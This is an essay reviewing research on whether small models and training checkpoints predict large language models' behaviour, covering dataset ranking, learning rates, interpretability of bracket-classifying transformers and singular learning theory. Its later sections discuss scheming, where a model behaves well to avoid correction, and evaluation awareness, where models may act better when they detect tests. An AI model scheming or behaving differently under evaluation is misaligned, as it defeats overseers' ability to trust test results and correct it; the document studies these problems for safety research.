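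Rankings of training choices are the most practical small-model findings to apply at larger scale. A company choosing between datasets can't afford to train a full-sized model on each, so it compares small models instead. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to the right choice. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs from different seeds for each combination. They stopped most of the second and third runs early.

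They ranked the datasets by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 possible pairs, they checked whether the dataset that scored higher with small models also scored higher at 1 billion parameters. This was true for about 80% of pairs with 150-million-parameter models, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and a 150-million-parameter run took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

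The success rate varied widely between benchmarks. The ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted from very small models. Predicting it on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, took much more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only predictions from partly trained 1-billion-parameter models were better than a trivial guess.

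How well small models predicted the better dataset also depended on the metric. Small models fail nearly every programming problem, so their accuracy is almost no help in telling which dataset is better for programming. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models gave to the correct solution, the share of correct predictions on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. On several benchmarks, including these two, it passed 80% with 0.01% of the compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model. Changing the metric did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

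The researchers also tried eight ways of extrapolating a curve fitted to results from several model sizes. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. That ranking gets a pair of datasets wrong whenever one overtakes the other between the small size and the large one, and the curves did cross frequently. It's hard to tell how many of these crossings were real, since accuracy at 1 billion parameters could vary between seeds by up to two percentage points on most tasks.

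This counts against the commenter's second claim, because a small model's abilities help to predict which dataset will produce a better large model. But it supports the first claim, since the researchers tested only outputs. And 1 billion parameters is a modest size, so the 80% may not hold for much larger models.

### Rankings that change with the learning rate

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) challenge this way of comparing datasets in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. Small runs usually use the same training settings for every dataset to keep the comparison fair, as *DataDecide* did at each size. In practice, companies tune a large model's settings to the dataset they have chosen. They therefore need to know which dataset is best after tuning, and a comparison with fixed settings may not show this.

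They show how fragile such a comparison can be with two versions of one dataset, one of which had more of its duplicate text removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better on the version with more duplicates at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. (The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.) A simplified calculation for a single training step shows why this can happen. The change in loss on held-out text is approximately

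$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ measures how well the training data point the weights in a useful direction, and $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Suppose dataset A has $g = 1$ and $h = 10$, while dataset B has $g = 0.9$ and $h = 4$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0088. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so the ranking reverses.

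As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the second term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing small models with larger ones tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at the low rates for three kinds of small model. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, these correlations correspond to about 78% and 88% of dataset pairs being ranked in the right order. The first figure is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*.

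A small model trained at such a low learning rate probably acquires few of the abilities that the large model will have, yet it ranks the datasets better. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because a run at a low rate mainly measures how similar the training text is to the test text. A small run can therefore help to choose data even if nothing about the timing, order or mechanism of its abilities carries over to the large model.

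Checkpoint tests can also help compare training methods. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logic before ordinary text and tested its checkpoints on 17 of the tasks that Liu and colleagues had used. At the end of training, it averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on ordinary text. A third model, trained first on sequences of matched brackets, averaged 80.3%. It had the same loss on ordinary text as the logic model, so loss alone would not have revealed the large difference in accuracy between them.

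The researchers also report that the logic model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the ordinary model. That figure is hard to interpret because the ordinary model finished below 80%. Either it had passed 80% earlier and fallen back, or the researchers measured the saving against the end of its run. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the specially prepared models reached 80%, which leaves out any task that only the ordinary model learned well.

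### Equal scores from different computations

None of this helps with behaviour that the tests do not cover. In the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Methods for making AI systems do what people want mostly work by choosing what the systems train on, but if the training data allow several solutions, good scores don't show which one the network has learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing cannot provide enough assurance for widely deployed general systems.

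They also use singular learning theory to explain why training might produce the wrong solution. When there are few examples, Bayesian learning can favour a simpler solution over a more accurate one, and the simpler one may not be what the developers intended. If both solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the simpler one however many examples there are. This applies to real training only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning, which the paper treats as a hypothesis.

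The same paper considers two objections, that this kind of understanding may be unnecessary and that it may be out of reach. It answers that people should not expect a shallow, empirical understanding of a powerful and dangerous technology to be enough. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that research on internal structure will succeed.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show that models can fit the same training data with different rules, and test whether a model's internals help predict which rule it will follow on unseen data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The strings either were properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like ((), so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. The string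 )( separates the two rules, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but the closing bracket comes first.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like )( most fell into two groups, one following the nesting rule and one the counting rule. A third, smaller group classified them only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. These models could not have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the malformed ones.

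The researchers then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. In some models, a head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all the others. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the unseen strings, and adding attention patterns to the training settings gave better predictions than the settings alone. But disabling these heads showed that some had made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule, so the heads helped predict the rule even though they did not carry it out.

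Earlier checkpoints helped to explain the third group. For a time earlier in training, some one-layer models that ended up counting gave answers to unseen strings that matched the first-bracket shortcut, even though they were already at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Weight decay tends to remove unused parts of a model, and the shortcut governed only one-layer models trained without it.

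Saphra, who co-wrote the study, has argued for years that researchers should study how models develop as well as the finished models. She earlier used class-specific neurons to make this case. The bracket models add to it, because a mechanism left over from early training can explain odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

A sceptic can still object that testing the model on one string, `)(`, is enough to tell nesting from counting. Li and colleagues had to know both rules to recognise the relevant heads, and anyone who knows the rules can write that string. Predicting behaviour from internals is more valuable when the unfamiliar inputs are hard to produce or not known in advance. The study does not show that the method works in those cases, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current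 interpretability.

### The case for theory and the commenter's test

Murfet valued the small-model studies mainly as tests of singular learning theory. He thought that an experiment confirming part of a general theory supports many more conclusions than an isolated one, and that a great many isolated experiments in machine learning had led nowhere. Once LLC estimates had proved reliable in small networks, he wanted to apply them to safety questions, such as what fine-tuning does to a model that has learned to deceive. But success in small models doesn't guarantee that the estimates will work in large ones.

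The commenter doubted that the behaviours people care about most would appear in clear stages. They expected a model to learn such behaviours across a large share of its parameters, either without any sharp transition or through a huge number of tiny ones that average out into something messier. They also thought that understanding a third of an effect would not be enough to be useful.

The evidence from small models can't settle this. Researchers have found compact circuits for completing names and years, but they chose those tasks partly because they suspected a compact circuit. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that a smooth loss curve can hide distinct improvements, which fits the commenter's picture of many small transitions. Their finding also suggests that researchers may be able to separate some of these transitions.

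Scheming, in which a model with its own aims deliberately behaves well to avoid correction, poses a further difficulty. The commenter argued that methods that rely on a model's internals are hard to test against scheming, because nobody has the internals of a scheming model to practise on. A small transformer trained on stories or arithmetic is a poor substitute. The commenter later said they had moved away from their argument somewhat.

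When Murfet asked what would reduce this scepticism, the commenter said their view would change a lot if singular learning theory made interesting predictions in some case, or notably improved anyone's ability to predict a model's downstream behaviour, even for a limited set of cases. Järviniemi wanted to give the field time to mature, but said he would be very sympathetic to criticism if it had produced no substantial new insight in two to three years. The two-year mark was July 2026, and the three-year mark is July 2027.

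The bracket study comes closest to passing the commenter's test, because it uses internals to predict behaviour on unseen inputs. But it relies on attention patterns rather than singular learning theory, and its inputs are easy to test directly. The forecasts of when Pythia models acquire an ability also count as predictions, and some were blind or preregistered, but a simple prompt can detect those abilities. The broader study of internals and training has therefore passed a weak version of the test, but singular learning theory has not passed it, because the LLC has not been used to make any such forecast.

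### Testing larger models directly

For many questions, researchers don't need small models as substitutes, because they can test larger models at several stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this to study whether models distinguish tests from real use. A model that does so might behave better during tests, which would make good results misleading. The paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

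The study covers six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For the two Olmo3 models, it follows evaluation awareness from the base model through later stages of training to a reasoning model. It examines the models' written output and activations, and whether their internal distinction between tests and real use influences their answers.

In all six models, a linear probe could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probe in the best layer ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is modest, and choosing the best of many layers inflates it somewhat. Test prompts may also differ from ordinary ones in style, so a probe could succeed by detecting style.

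Models that treat tests differently from real use are one of the few cases where direct testing may fail for a reason that better prompts or metrics can't easily fix. Small transformers can't stand in for large ones here, because a model with a few million parameters is unlikely to make that distinction. They could still help check the probing method. Researchers could build an artificial task in which they control the style of the prompts and whether telling the styles apart helps with the task, then measure how often a probe detects a distinction that the model never uses.
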